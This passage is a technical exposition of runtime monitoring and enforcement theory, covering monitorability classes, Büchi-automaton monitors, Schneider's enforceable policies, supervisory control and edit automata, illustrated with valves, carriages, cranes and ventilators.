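| safety together with guarantee | obligation | ((parked ∨ creeping) U clear) ∨ □parked |
| obligation | BLS monitorable | □(open → ◇close) ∨ ◇shutoff |
| BLS monitorable | weakly monitorable | test ∧ □◇breath |
| weakly monitorable | all properties | □(open → ◇close) |

The third requirement adapts a formula by Bauer and colleagues to the carriage. Until a sensor reports the rail clear, the carriage must stand still or creep, and it may creep only if the report eventually comes. If the carriage creeps forever and the report never comes, the trace violates the rule but has no bad prefix, so the rule is not a safety property. If the carriage stands still forever and the report never comes, the trace satisfies the rule but has no good prefix, so the rule is not a guarantee property either. It is an obligation property because it joins a guarantee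 property to a safety property with "or".

The fourth adds an exception to the valve rule: every "open" needs a later "close" unless someone shuts off the water main at some point. No prefix is ugly, because any prefix becomes good if a shutoff follows. The rule is still not an obligation property. If the main had no shutoff, the rule would reduce to □(open → ◇close), which is not an obligation property because every prefix is ugly for it. Ruling out an event never takes a property out of the obligation class, so the original rule is not in that class either.

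The fifth requires a ventilator to run a self-test in its first step and to keep delivering breaths (□◇breath). A first step without a self-test is a bad prefix. After a successful self-test, only □◇breath remains, and no finite observation can decide it, so the monitor can detect a violation only in the first step.

Strong monitorability is of little use for a machine that runs for years. A property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety and a guarantee property. Peled and Havelund, in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, show how little such a property can require. The prefixes that are still undecided form a tree, and if only finitely many different steps are possible, each prefix has finitely many branches. If the tree were infinite, it would contain an infinite path, which would be a trace that never gets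 a verdict. Strong monitorability rules out such a trace, so the tree is finite and the verdict arrives within some fixed number of steps. A strongly monitorable rule, such as "the valve receives 'close' within its first three steps", therefore restricts only the beginning of a run.

BLS monitorability has a practical advantage over the weak version, because combining finitely many BLS monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another BLS monitorable rule. The proof extends a prefix until it settles the first rule, then the second, and so on. Combining two weakly monitorable rules can produce one that isn't weakly monitorable. "The first step contains a self-test, or the ventilator keeps delivering breaths" has good prefixes, and so does "the first step contains no self-test, or the ventilator keeps delivering breaths". Together they are equivalent to □◇breath, on which a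 monitor can never reach a verdict. BLS monitorability can also fail when infinitely many rules are combined. A monitor can confirm "at least n breaths" for any single n, but not for every n at once.

### A finer division than safety and liveness

Peled and Havelund classify properties by the verdicts a monitor could reach. They consider whether a monitor can always, sometimes or never detect a violation from a finite prefix of the trace, and whether it can always, sometimes or never detect satisfaction that way. This gives nine classes, and the rules for the toy machines include an example of each.

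| | Satisfaction always shows | Satisfaction sometimes shows | Satisfaction never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation always shows** | ◯close | closed W stopped | □(−2 ≤ *a* ≤ 2) |
| **Violation sometimes shows** | closed U stopped | ((parked ∨ creeping) U clear) ∨ □parked | □(−2 ≤ *a* ≤ 2) ∧ ◇(*a* ≠ 0) |
| **Violation never shows** | ◇close | □¬open ∨ ◇close | □(open → ◇close) |

The top row contains the safety properties and the bottom row the liveness properties. The left column contains the guarantee properties and the right column the morbidity properties, which are the complements of liveness properties. Every property in the top row or the left column is BLS monitorable. No property in the bottom right corner is even weakly monitorable, and Peled and Havelund describe such properties as having zero monitoring information.

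For the other three classes, the table does not determine whether a property is monitorable. The carriage that must keep to its range and eventually move is BLS monitorable, because a command outside the range could always follow. The ventilator with the self-test belongs to the same class, since a monitor can detect some of its violations but never its satisfaction. However, a successful self-test is an ugly prefix for it. So an engineer who knows which kinds of verdict are possible at the start of a run may still not know whether they will remain possible.

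### Building a monitor from two automata

The usual construction, which Peled and Havelund trace to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, uses one Büchi automaton for the formula φ and another for its negation ¬φ. These automata may be non-deterministic, meaning one step can lead to several next states.

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, delete every state from which no accepted continuation exists.
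3. While the machine runs, keep for each automaton the set of all states it could have reached.
4. If the set for ¬φ becomes empty, no continuation can violate φ, so report "satisfied". If the set for φ becomes empty, no continuation can satisfy φ, so report "violated". Otherwise report "not yet known".

Under the rule ¬open U low, the valve may not receive "open" until the sensor has reported a low level. The automaton for this rule starts in "waiting" and stays there while neither "open" nor "low" occurs. A low reading takes it to "met", an accepting state that it never leaves. If "open" occurs in "waiting" without a low reading, the automaton has no transition to take.

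The automaton for the negation starts in "pending" and stays there while neither event occurs. An "open" without a low reading moves it to "broken", where it stays. A low reading in "pending" leaves it with no transition. Both states are accepting, because a trace without any low reading also violates the rule.

| Step | Event | Possible states for the rule | Possible states for the negation | Verdict |
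|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | waiting | pending | not yet known |
| 1 | level middle | waiting | pending | not yet known |
| 2 | level low | met | none | satisfied |
| 3 | open | met | none | satisfied |

If "open" had arrived in step 1, the set for the rule would have become empty and the verdict would have been "violated".

For □(open → ◇close) neither set ever becomes empty. The automaton for the rule only tracks whether a "close" is outstanding, and it has a transition for every event. The automaton for the negation has a state "watching" that it can always stay in. At each "open" it can also move to "abandoned", which represents the case where no "close" follows. A later "close" removes "abandoned" from the set, but "watching" remains.

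The resulting monitor has finitely many states, so a local checker can run it, but it may have very many. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) gives an upper bound that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A device can avoid storing all these states by computing the two sets as it runs. Peled and Havelund note that each step may still take time exponential in the length of the formula.

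Some monitors instead rewrite the formula after each step into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, ◇close stays the same until a "close" arrives and then becomes "true". Amjad and colleagues prove that this gives the same verdicts as LTL3, provided that the monitor detects every formula that all traces satisfy and every formula that no trace satisfies. Fast simplification rules may miss some of these formulas. After "lock", the two rules for the lockable valve leave the requirement □¬open ∧ ◇open. A monitor that doesn't detect the contradiction reports "not yet known" as long as no "open" arrives.

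### Checking monitorability in advance

The same construction can show whether a property is worth monitoring. Each state of the monitor combines the two automata's sets. A prefix is ugly if it leads to a state from which neither set can ever become empty, and the property is BLS monitorable if no such state is reachable. Peled and Havelund also propose making this check while the machine runs, so that the operator learns when no further verdict is possible. For the ventilator, that point would come right after the self-test.

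Researchers disagree about how hard the check is for a temporal formula. Bollig states that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and that it is in EXPSPACE, so exponential memory suffices. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) claims that polynomial memory is enough, while Peled and Havelund claim that the problem is as hard as any in EXPSPACE. These two claims contradict each other, because some problems that can be solved with exponential memory are known to be unsolvable with polynomial memory. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* reports that its authors could not prove any hardness beyond PSPACE.

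Peled and Havelund's argument relies on the false claim that, for any formula ψ that some trace satisfies, ◇ψ is monitorable exactly when ψ has a good prefix. Let ψ require infinitely many high readings if the current step contains "open", and only finitely many if it doesn't. This ψ has no good prefix, because later readings can always violate it, but ◇ψ is monitorable. Any prefix can be extended to include one step with "open" and one without. If the trace then has infinitely many high readings, the step with "open" satisfies ψ, and if it has only finitely many, the other step does, so every continuation satisfies ◇ψ. Their lower bound may still be true, but it needs another proof.

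The dispute matters little for a valve, because engineers run the check once, before installation, and their formulas are usually short. The 2010 paper shows that the check takes only polynomial time if engineers write the requirement directly as a deterministic Büchi automaton.

### Violations that no program can recognise

A program can also always recognise the bad prefixes of a temporal formula, which is not true of every safety property. According to *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011), the first definition of monitorability, by Viswanathan and Kim, included this requirement. It defines a property as monitorable if it is a safety property and its bad prefixes are recursively enumerable, meaning that some program eventually recognises every bad prefix but may run forever on a prefix that is not bad.

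Suppose a robot accepts programs as commands, and every program it receives must eventually finish. This requirement is a safety property, because the commands received so far form a bad prefix as soon as they include a program that never finishes. But Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can recognise all the programs that never finish, so no monitor can detect every violation, however much memory it has.

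The opposite rule, that no program the robot receives may ever finish, does meet Viswanathan and Kim's condition. It might apply to control loops that have to keep running. The monitor can run a copy of each program and report a violation if the copy finishes, though there is no limit on how long the copy may take to finish.

Requiring a proof avoids the difficulty. A device can easily check the rule "every program arrives with a valid proof that it finishes", and Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts would use rules of this kind. This rule is stricter than the original because it also excludes programs that would finish but arrive without a valid proof.

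### Whether a possible verdict is enough

BLS monitorability can be a weak guarantee because it requires only that a definite verdict remain possible. The valve rule with the shutoff clause is BLS monitorable, but its only possible definite verdict is "satisfied", which the monitor reaches only when someone shuts off the water. If the valve sticks open and floods the building for a month, the monitor reports "not yet known" the whole time.

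Falcone and colleagues object that the definition also hides differences between prefixes. Their example has the form □*p* ∨ ◇*q*, like the rule that a valve never opens or eventually closes. Suppose one valve has never opened and another has opened but not yet closed. LTL3 gives "not yet known" for both. But if the machines stopped now, only the first valve would have met the requirement.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split "not yet known" into two provisional verdicts, possibly satisfied and possibly violated. The monitor chooses between them by treating the prefix as a complete trace. This works rather well for □(open → ◇close), because the verdict is "possibly violated" exactly while a "close" is outstanding. It works badly for the ventilator's rule □◇breath, because a finite trace meets that rule only if its last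 step contains a breath. With a breath every 4 s and steps of 0.1 s, a ventilator that is working perfectly gets "possibly violated" in 39 steps out of 40. Amjad and colleagues make the same criticism using the example of a flashing light.

Provisional verdicts also make it too easy to call a property monitorable. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier describe an alternative definition in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, under which a specification is monitorable if a program can decide whether each finite trace meets it. That definition may be reasonable for a status display, but an operator can't treat a provisional verdict as proof of a fault.

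*An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, defines monitorability by what a monitor guarantees. A monitor must at least be *sound*, meaning that its definite verdicts are never wrong. A monitor that never gives a verdict is also sound, so the paper adds further conditions. An *informative* monitor gives a definite verdict on at least one trace, and a *persistently informative* one can still do so after any prefix. These two conditions correspond to weak and BLS monitorability. A *violation-complete* monitor reports every violation, and a *satisfaction-complete* one reports every trace that meets the requirement.

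The problem with the shutoff rule is that its monitor is persistently informative only about satisfaction. An engineer who wants an alarm when a valve fails to close needs a violation-complete monitor. Such monitors exist only for safety properties, so the engineer has to put a deadline on the "close".

Aceto and colleagues also allow for runs that stop. A machine might stop before its first event, so a monitor that is complete in both directions must already have a verdict on the empty trace. Verdicts are permanent, so every other trace must get the same one. The only requirements with such monitors are therefore the one that allows everything and the one that allows nothing.

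Even a violation-complete monitor may report a violation too late to be useful, as the 20-year deadline for the valve shows, because none of these definitions limits how long the verdict may take. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* ends with the question of whether a more robust notion of monitorability exists that is still useful. For an actuator, such a notion would have to account for the time left before harm occurs, which depends on the tank or the carriage as well as on the formula.

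## Refusing commands: what a gate can and cannot prevent

A monitor can report a violation as it happens, but a gate must act before it happens. If a controller sends the carriage's motor a command to accelerate at 5 m/s², the gate must accept or refuse the command before it reaches the motor. All the gate can do about a bad command is refuse it. This creates two difficulties that a monitor doesn't have. The gate needs a definite answer for every command, and it can't prevent violations that happen when no command arrives, because it has nothing to refuse.

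The first difficulty is the rule that no program the robot receives may ever finish. A monitor can run a copy of each program and detect a violation if the copy finishes, but a gate would have to determine in advance whether the program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

### Schneider's argument

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that check each file access work this way. Such a mechanism's decisions depend only on the steps so far. It can't analyse all the program's possible runs in advance, as a compiler might, or rewrite the program. Schneider argues from three premises about any policy that such a mechanism enforces.

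1. *The policy concerns single executions.* The mechanism sees one run, so there must be a test that accepts or rejects each run by itself, and a program meets the policy exactly when all its runs pass the test. This excludes policies on information flow. Whether an observer can infer a secret from a program's output depends on what the output would have been in other runs.
2. *The decision cannot use the future.* If the test rejects a finite run *u*, it must also reject every continuation *uv*. The program might stop after *u*, so the mechanism can't let *u* pass in the hope that later steps will put things right.
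3. *Rejection comes after finitely many steps.* If the test rejects an infinite run, it must already reject some finite prefix of that run.

Any run that violates the policy has a finite prefix that the test rejects (third premise), and no continuation of that prefix is acceptable (second premise). Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the policy a safety property. So a mechanism that works only by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties.

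One of Schneider's examples is a shop that must serve a customer who has paid. After the payment, a mechanism can refuse every operation except the service, but the shop can still do nothing. Likewise, a gate at the valve can refuse every command except "close" after an "open", but it cannot ensure that a "close" is ever sent.

When the theorem rules out enforcing a policy exactly, a gate can sometimes enforce a stricter safety property that implies the policy. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow do this. These mechanisms also stop some runs that the policy allows.

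Engineers can also put several gates in series, so that only commands allowed by every gate reach the machine. Each rule can then have its own simple device. But together the rules may block every command. If one gate blocks the command to start a pump until the spindle turns, and another blocks the command to start the spindle until the pump runs, neither will ever start.

### Why some safety properties are not enforceable

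The converse of Schneider's theorem is false, because some safety properties can't be enforced by terminating the program. His counterexample is a policy that nobody may be denied the use of a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, like the ventilator's deadline, but time keeps passing after the program is terminated, so termination doesn't prevent the violation.

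If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, stopping the program enforces it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Such a limit may be good enough for a computer, but it would be a bad rule for the ventilator, because switching the ventilator off after 99 steps without a breath would satisfy "at most 100 steps without a breath".

Schneider also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the mechanism and that the mechanism can observe every relevant step. A rule against sending messages does little good if the program can send one in a way that the rule's definition of "send" leaves out. For a valve, the engineer has to look for ways to open it that bypass the mechanism, such as a maintenance port or a handwheel.

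Schneider also considers safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people. In 1989, John Rushby argued that security kernels, the small trusted cores of some operating systems, could protect such systems too, and concluded informally that kernels can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. Schneider extends the argument to mechanisms outside a kernel. He writes that safety-critical systems mostly involve safety properties, and he sees "no impediments" to using his mechanisms there. This seems too optimistic, because many requirements on dangerous machines are deadlines in seconds, like his own counterexample, and he doesn't consider what a machine does after its controller is stopped.

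### Controllable and observable-only events

Basin and colleagues repaired the theorem by distinguishing controllable from observable-only events. Before each event, the mechanism checks whether the trace would still comply with the policy. If it wouldn't, the mechanism stops the system when the event is controllable, but can only detect the violation when the event is observable-only. Observable-only events include clock ticks and changes that somebody else has the authority to make, such as an administrator giving a user new permissions.

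They require enforcement to be *sound*, meaning it lets no violating run through, and *transparent*, meaning it never stops a compliant run. Without transparency, a device that refuses every command would count as enforcing almost any property.

Let *O* be the set of observable-only events and *U* the set of traces that can occur at all. *U* contains finite as well as infinite traces, and every prefix of a trace in *U* is also in *U*. Basin and colleagues call a property *P* a safety property relative to *U* and *O* if

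for every *t* ∈ *U* with *t* ∉ *P* there is a finite prefix *u* of *t* such that *u* does not end in an event from *O*, and *uv* ∉ *P* ∩ *U* for every *v*.

This definition requires that a violation already be unavoidable at a moment when the gate could still have refused something, whereas the ordinary definition requires only that some prefix be bad. The two definitions agree if *O* is empty and every trace is possible.

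Assume that an algorithm can determine which finite traces belong to *U*. Basin and colleagues prove that a mechanism can enforce *P* exactly when three conditions hold:

1. *P* is a safety property relative to *U* and *O*.
2. An algorithm can decide, for every finite trace, whether it is the beginning of some trace in *P* ∩ *U*.
3. The empty trace satisfies *P*.

Unlike Schneider's, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The second excludes the rule about the robot's programs. The third ensures that the system complies before it has done anything. When all three hold, the gate lets an event through if the trace so far, with that event added, is still the beginning of a compliant trace. The first condition ensures that an observable-only event always passes this test.

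### Two policies with the same time limit

Basin and colleagues compare two policies that illustrate the difference. One forbids a login within three time units of a failure, and the other requires delivery within three time units of a request.

To enforce the login policy, a gate counts the ticks since the last failure and refuses logins until it has counted four. Three ticks would not be enough, because the first may come immediately after the failure, and the three would then cover little more than two time units. The gate cannot control failures or ticks, but it doesn't need to, since only a login can complete a violation.

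Under the delivery policy, the trace "request, tick, tick, tick" is compliant, because a delivery could still come before the next tick. If a fourth tick comes first, the trace violates the policy, and the gate can't prevent this because it can't refuse a tick. It couldn't have intervened earlier either, because the last event before the ticks was the request, which the policy allows.

The same two patterns occur in rules for a motor and a valve, with one tick per second:

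| Policy | Event that completes a violation | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No login within 3 time units of a failure | login (controllable) | yes |
| The motor does not start within 3 s of a fault signal | "start" (controllable) | yes |
| Delivery within 3 time units of a request | tick (observable-only) | no |
| The valve receives "close" within 3 s of a high reading | tick (observable-only) | no |

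After a high reading, a gate on the valve can refuse every command except "close", but it can't cause a "close" to be sent. An enforcer that can insert commands could meet the deadline for closing the valve by sending "close" itself.

### Checking enforceability in advance

For a deterministic automaton, an engineer can check the first condition almost by inspection. The engineer deletes the states from which no compliant continuation exists, then looks for a remaining state that has no transition for an observable-only event that could occur there. The automaton for the valve's deadline has one state for "no high reading outstanding" and four more that count from zero to three ticks since the reading. The last of these has no transition for a tick, so no gate can enforce the rule. In the motor's automaton, the only missing transitions are for "start".

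The general problem is harder. Basin and colleagues prove that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete for policies given as finite automata, including non-deterministic ones, or as temporal formulas. This means the problem can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. For formulas with numerical time limits, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, the equivalent for exponential memory. One reason is that a limit of 600 ticks takes only three digits to write, but an automaton needs hundreds of states to count that far.

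No algorithm can decide enforceability for every context-free policy, the kind that an automaton needs a stack to recognise. The proof starts from the known result that no algorithm can determine whether such an automaton *A* accepts every finite sequence. It uses a policy that allows the empty trace, all infinite traces, and the finite traces that *A* accepts. If *A* rejects a non-empty finite trace, that trace violates the policy but has a compliant infinite continuation, so the policy isn't a safety property. The policy is therefore enforceable only if *A* accepts every non-empty finite trace, and an algorithm that decided enforceability would also decide whether *A* does.

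Some context-free policies are still enforceable. Basin and colleagues give the example of a system that must undo all its actions in reverse order after a failure, as a robot arm might when backing out of a machine. The checker needs a stack with no fixed size limit to remember the movements, so a local checker can't enforce the policy. A gate with enough memory can enforce it if the gate can prevent every event, including failures. If failures are observable-only, it can't, because the arm may fail again on the way out.

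### Supervisory control

Control engineers had used the same division of events 25 years earlier. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied machines that move from state to state through separate events. Their supervisor is a gate that watches the events and can disable some of them. It cannot prevent others, such as a factory breakdown or a lost message. A later history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), distinguishes this original kind of supervisor, a "disabling agent", from the usual controller, a "forcing agent".

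An anonymous reviewer for one journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the paper appeared only in the third journal that considered it.

The theory starts from the set *L* of all finite event sequences that the machine can produce. The engineer specifies a smaller set *K* of sequences to allow, which contains every prefix of its members. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), call *K* *controllable* if

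whenever *w* ∈ *K*, *e* is an uncontrollable event and *we* ∈ *L*, then *we* ∈ *K*.

The specification must allow any uncontrollable event that can happen. A supervisor that allows exactly the sequences in *K* exists if and only if *K* is controllable and not empty. Basin and colleagues derive the same condition in their proof, with *U* in place of *L* and the beginnings of compliant traces in place of *K*. They add infinite traces and the question of what an algorithm can decide. They acknowledge that control theory commonly divides events this way, and claim only to be the first to study such divisions for policy enforcement.

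In supervisory control, a specification *K* that is not controllable still has a largest controllable subset. Enforcing that subset gives the least restrictive supervisor that keeps to *K*. If automata with *m* and *n* states describe *L* and *K*, an algorithm finds the subset in at most *mn* rounds.

The largest controllable subset can be disappointingly restrictive. Suppose that a valve starts closed and must receive "close" within 3 s of every "open". Each "tick" marks one second, and the supervisor cannot refuse it. After "open, tick, tick, tick", another tick would break the rule, so the supervisor must prevent that sequence. The sequence itself ends in a tick, so the supervisor must also prevent "open, tick, tick", and so on back to "open". The supervisor can refuse "open" because that command is controllable, so the largest controllable subset is the one in which the valve never opens.

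If the deadline runs from a high reading instead, there may be no supervisor that can enforce the rule. The reading could come first, the ticks could follow without a "close", and the supervisor can prevent none of this, so nothing remains of *K*. But suppose *L* includes the fact about the plant that the level can be high only after the valve has opened. Then a supervisor exists again, and it keeps the valve shut for good. If *L* also includes the fact that the controller always sends "close" in time, the rule holds without any supervisor. What a gate can enforce thus depends on what its designer knows about the rest of the system, and on whether that knowledge is right.

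Ramadge and Wonham demonstrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The animals could represent automated vehicles in a factory. The supervisor can close every door except one. It must keep the animals from ever being in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The solution is a supervisor with two states. When the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. When the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and confines the mouse to three rooms from which it can return.

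The requirement that a return always remain possible concerns what could happen as well as what does, so it is not a property of traces, and Schneider's mechanism could not enforce it as such. A supervisor designed from a description of the whole maze can enforce it, but such descriptions can become very large because the states of separate machines multiply. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have almost ten million combined states. The problem is harder still if the supervisor can't observe every event, because in general there is then no single least restrictive solution.

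### Refusing a command or redesigning the controller

An engineer with a full description of the controller might remove its bad behaviour before the machine runs instead of refusing commands later. In *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues compare the two approaches for safety properties. Synthesis deletes from the system's description the transitions that lead to a violation. Suppression leaves the system unchanged and hides its bad actions from the outside world. For every formula in its logic, the paper constructs a suppressing device that leaves the same finite traces as synthesis does, so the two results satisfy the same safety properties.

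A redesigned controller and a gated one can send a valve the same sequences of commands and still behave differently. Suppose a faulty controller sends "open" and then, unpredictably, either "close" or a second "open". Synthesis removes the second "open" from the controller, so the only possible next command is "close". A gate leaves the controller unchanged but refuses the second "open" and everything after it. In both cases the valve can receive only "open, close, open, close" and so on, broken off at any point. But the gated controller may try the second "open", after which the valve stays open for good, whereas the redesigned controller can always send "close" after "open".

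Aceto and colleagues give the example of a server that sometimes answers a request twice when it should write to its log. They prove that no suppressing device can make this server equivalent to the synthesised one under a stricter comparison, which also covers what each system can still do at every point. The stricter comparison is the relevant one for a tank that is filling up.

When a gate suppresses an action, the system still executes it, and only its effect on the outside disappears. A controller whose "close" has been refused may therefore carry on as though the valve were shut. Basin and colleagues describe an arrangement that avoids this, in which the system requests permission before each controllable action and tries something else if refused. The comparison by Aceto and colleagues also assumes that every action is controllable, so it doesn't cover deadlines that can be violated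 by the passage of time.

### What refusal does to a machine

In Schneider's theory, a refusal ends the run. His second premise implies that this is always acceptable, because if a run complies with the policy, so does every initial part of it. This is reasonable for a program that sends forbidden messages, but a machine's physical state persists after its last command. A crane may still be holding a load, and the water in a tank may still be hot.

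When the gate refuses a command, the motor must still either turn or not, so the engineer has to choose a fallback command to send to the actuator instead. The usual choices are to hold the last value, send zero, or cut the power.

A 2 kW heater sits in a tank with 10 litres of water at 60 °C. The controller commands 5 kW, and the gate refuses because this is out of range. If the heater holds its last value of 2 kW and no acceptable command follows, the water boils after about 14 minutes, ignoring heat losses. Sending zero is better here, but worse if the heater protects a water pipe from frost or keeps a premature baby warm. Cutting the power has the same drawback, and it may also switch off the thermometer that would have shown the problem.

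For a crane, holding the last value is dangerous whenever the load is moving. A load coming down at 0.5 m/s from a height of 3 m reaches the ground in 6 s, even if someone is standing there. Sending zero stops the load if commands are speeds. If they are motor torques, zero means the motor no longer holds the load, which falls 3 m in about 0.8 s if nothing else slows it. Cutting the power is safe on a hoist whose brake is closed by a spring and needs electricity to open, but it drops the load on a crane that lifts scrap iron with an electromagnet. If a crane carrying a load sideways at 1 m/s on a 10 m cable stops dead, the load still swings on by about another metre.

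A ventilator has no harmless constant command, because it must alternate between a higher pressure, which fills the patient's lungs, and a lower one, which lets them empty. Holding the last value either keeps the lungs full or leaves them without a new breath, depending on when the command is refused. Zero pressure lets the patient breathe out but not in. Cutting the power does the same and may also silence the alarm. All three options miss the 10 s deadline for the next breath, so the only adequate fallback is another controller that keeps delivering breaths.

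The right choice can also change while a machine is running. Refusing to let a drone take off, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, keeps it on the ground, but refusing a command in mid-air does not determine how the drone should come down. Zero acceleration is harmless when the carriage is stationary, but at 3 m/s it lets the carriage coast towards the wall.

Schneider also considers notifying the program of a refused step so that it can try another. He finds that making this optional leaves the set of enforceable policies unchanged, but making it compulsory shrinks the set, because some safety properties allow no further step. His mechanism can therefore enforce some policies only because it can stop the program for good, which isn't always possible with the heater, the crane or the ventilator.

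The theory of Basin and colleagues can accommodate the physical effect of a refusal if *U* describes what the machine does when no command arrives, and some deadlines then become enforceable. Suppose a valve must never stay open for more than 3 s at a time. An ordinary valve stays in its current position without commands, so a gate can enforce this limit only by keeping the valve shut. If the valve has a spring that closes it unless it receives "keep open" every second, the gate can let three of these commands through in a row and refuse the fourth, and the spring shuts the valve on time. The spring also shuts the valve if the controller crashes and sends nothing. The right direction for the spring depends on what the valve does. It should close the valve on a tank that might overflow, but open one on a pipe that carries cooling water to a furnace.

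## Replacing, inserting and delaying commands

A gate can meet a deadline for closing a valve only if something else, such as a spring, closes it. An enforcer can send "close" itself, and it can also replace or delay commands, so it can enforce requirements that a gate can't, including some liveness properties. But the theory of enforcers began with computer programs, and it treats commands as entries in a list that the enforcer may rearrange. A valve acts on each command when it arrives, which changes what the sensors report and what the controller sends next.

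### Edit automata

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled an enforcer as an automaton that edits the sequence of events a program tries to execute. In the simplest version, it looks at the next event and then does one of two things:

- *insert*: output an event of its own, and look at the same input event again;
- *suppress*: remove the input event and output nothing.

The automaton builds its other reactions from insertion and suppression. To replace an acceleration command of 5 m/s² with one of 2 m/s², it inserts the new command and suppresses the original. To let a command through, it inserts a copy and suppresses the original. To stop a program permanently, it suppresses all commands from then on.

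The 2003 theory covered only runs that end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended it to runs that may go on forever in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They too require an editing device to be sound (its output always satisfies the property) and transparent (it leaves any input that already satisfies the property unchanged). They also judge finite traces, because a program may stop at any time. A finite trace satisfies "every 'open' is followed by a 'close'" if each "open" has its "close" before the trace ends.

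They call *P* an *infinite renewal property* if, for every infinite trace *t*,

*t* ∈ *P* exactly when infinitely many prefixes of *t* are in *P*.

An edit automaton can enforce such a property by withholding events:

1. While the input so far violates *P*, suppress each new event and store it.
2. When a new event makes the input so far satisfy *P*, output all the stored events in their original order, followed by the new one.

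If the whole input satisfies *P*, there is always another prefix that satisfies *P*, so the automaton eventually outputs every event. If the input violates *P*, the automaton outputs only the longest prefix that satisfies *P*. The output satisfies *P* in both cases. The method also requires that the empty trace satisfies *P* and that an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace does.

Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. Edit automata can enforce slightly more than this class. When only one acceptable continuation remains and the automaton can compute it, the automaton can ignore further input and produce that continuation itself.

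The rule "every 'open' is followed by a 'close'" is an infinite renewal property for a single valve, because each "close" completes another acceptable prefix. With two valves it is not. Consider the sequence

open 1, open 2, close 1, open 1, close 2, open 2, close 1, …

Every "open" is eventually followed by its "close", but at least one of the two valves is always open, so no non-empty prefix of the command sequence is acceptable. An enforcer that waits for an acceptable prefix would wait forever. Separate enforcers for the two valves would each reach acceptable prefixes, but they would change the order of commands between the valves.

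Withholding commands also takes memory, and edit automata may have infinitely many states. Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte proved that an edit automaton with finitely many states can enforce a property only if a finite automaton recognises it and every cycle in that automaton passes through an accepting state. If a controller may repeat "open" any number of times before it sends "close", the automaton has a cycle without an accepting state. The enforcer would have to store the number of "open" commands it is withholding, which a local checker can't do. Also forbidding two "open" commands in a row removes the problem.

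### Withholding "open" from a valve

Suppose a controller opens the tank's valve and sends "close" when the level sensor reports "high". An edit automaton enforces the rule as follows.

1. The controller sends "open". The enforcer suppresses it and waits for "close".
2. The valve stays shut, so no water flows into the tank.
3. The sensor never reports "high", so the controller never sends "close".
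4. The enforcer never releases "open".

Neither command is executed. The theorem still holds, because the controller's input was a single "open" without a "close", and the enforcer correctly output nothing. But the input violated the rule only because the enforcer withheld the "open". Without an enforcer, the controller would have filled the tank and closed the valve.

A controller that works by the clock gets no further. Suppose it sends "close" 60 s after "open", whatever the sensor reports.

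| Time | Controller sends | Enforcer holds | Valve receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | open | open | nothing |
| 1–59 s | nothing | open | nothing |
| 60 s | close | nothing | open, close |

If the enforcer withholds "open" until "close" arrives, the valve opens and shuts within a moment, and the tank stays almost empty. If the trace includes clock ticks, the enforcer is also not transparent, because it changes input that complied with the rule. It can't withhold the ticks, so "open, 60 ticks, close" becomes "60 ticks, open, close".

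Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. It also can't withhold an action that might have a different effect if performed later, which includes most commands to a moving machine.

Ligatti and colleagues had already defined a stricter standard, *precise enforcement*, under which the enforcer must release each event of an acceptable input before it considers the next. They recommend it where delay would change what the program does, as in interactive applications that wait for an action to return a value. The same reasoning applies to a controller that waits for a sensor reading. But under this standard, edit automata are no more powerful than automata that can only stop the program, as Bielova and Massacci (2008) recount in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*

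### What happens to bad input

Bielova and Massacci tried to derive a published example of an edit automaton from the theorem in the same paper, and could not. In the example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. The hand-written automaton issues a warning if a customer takes apples and then does something other than pay. The automaton constructed from the theorem outputs only the longest acceptable prefix of the input. If a customer takes one apple, browses, and then pays for and takes two more, the hand-written automaton outputs a warning and the second purchase, while the constructed one outputs nothing because the first apple remains unpaid.

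The two automata can both count as enforcing the rule because soundness and transparency say very little about bad input. The output must satisfy the property, but it need not resemble what the program tried to do. Suppose the carriage's controller sends the accelerations 1, 5, 0 and −2 m/s², and the permitted range is −2 to +2. Three enforcers could respond differently:

| Enforcer | Motor receives |
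|---|---|
| Built by the theorem | 1, then nothing ever again |
| Replaces the bad command with the nearest permitted one | 1, 2, 0, −2 |
| Replaces the bad command with full braking | 1, −2, 0, −2 |

All three are sound and transparent. The best one depends on the carriage's position, which isn't part of the range rule. Bielova later proposed also requiring predictability, which limits how freely an enforcer may transform bad input.

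### Events that an enforcer can only partly control

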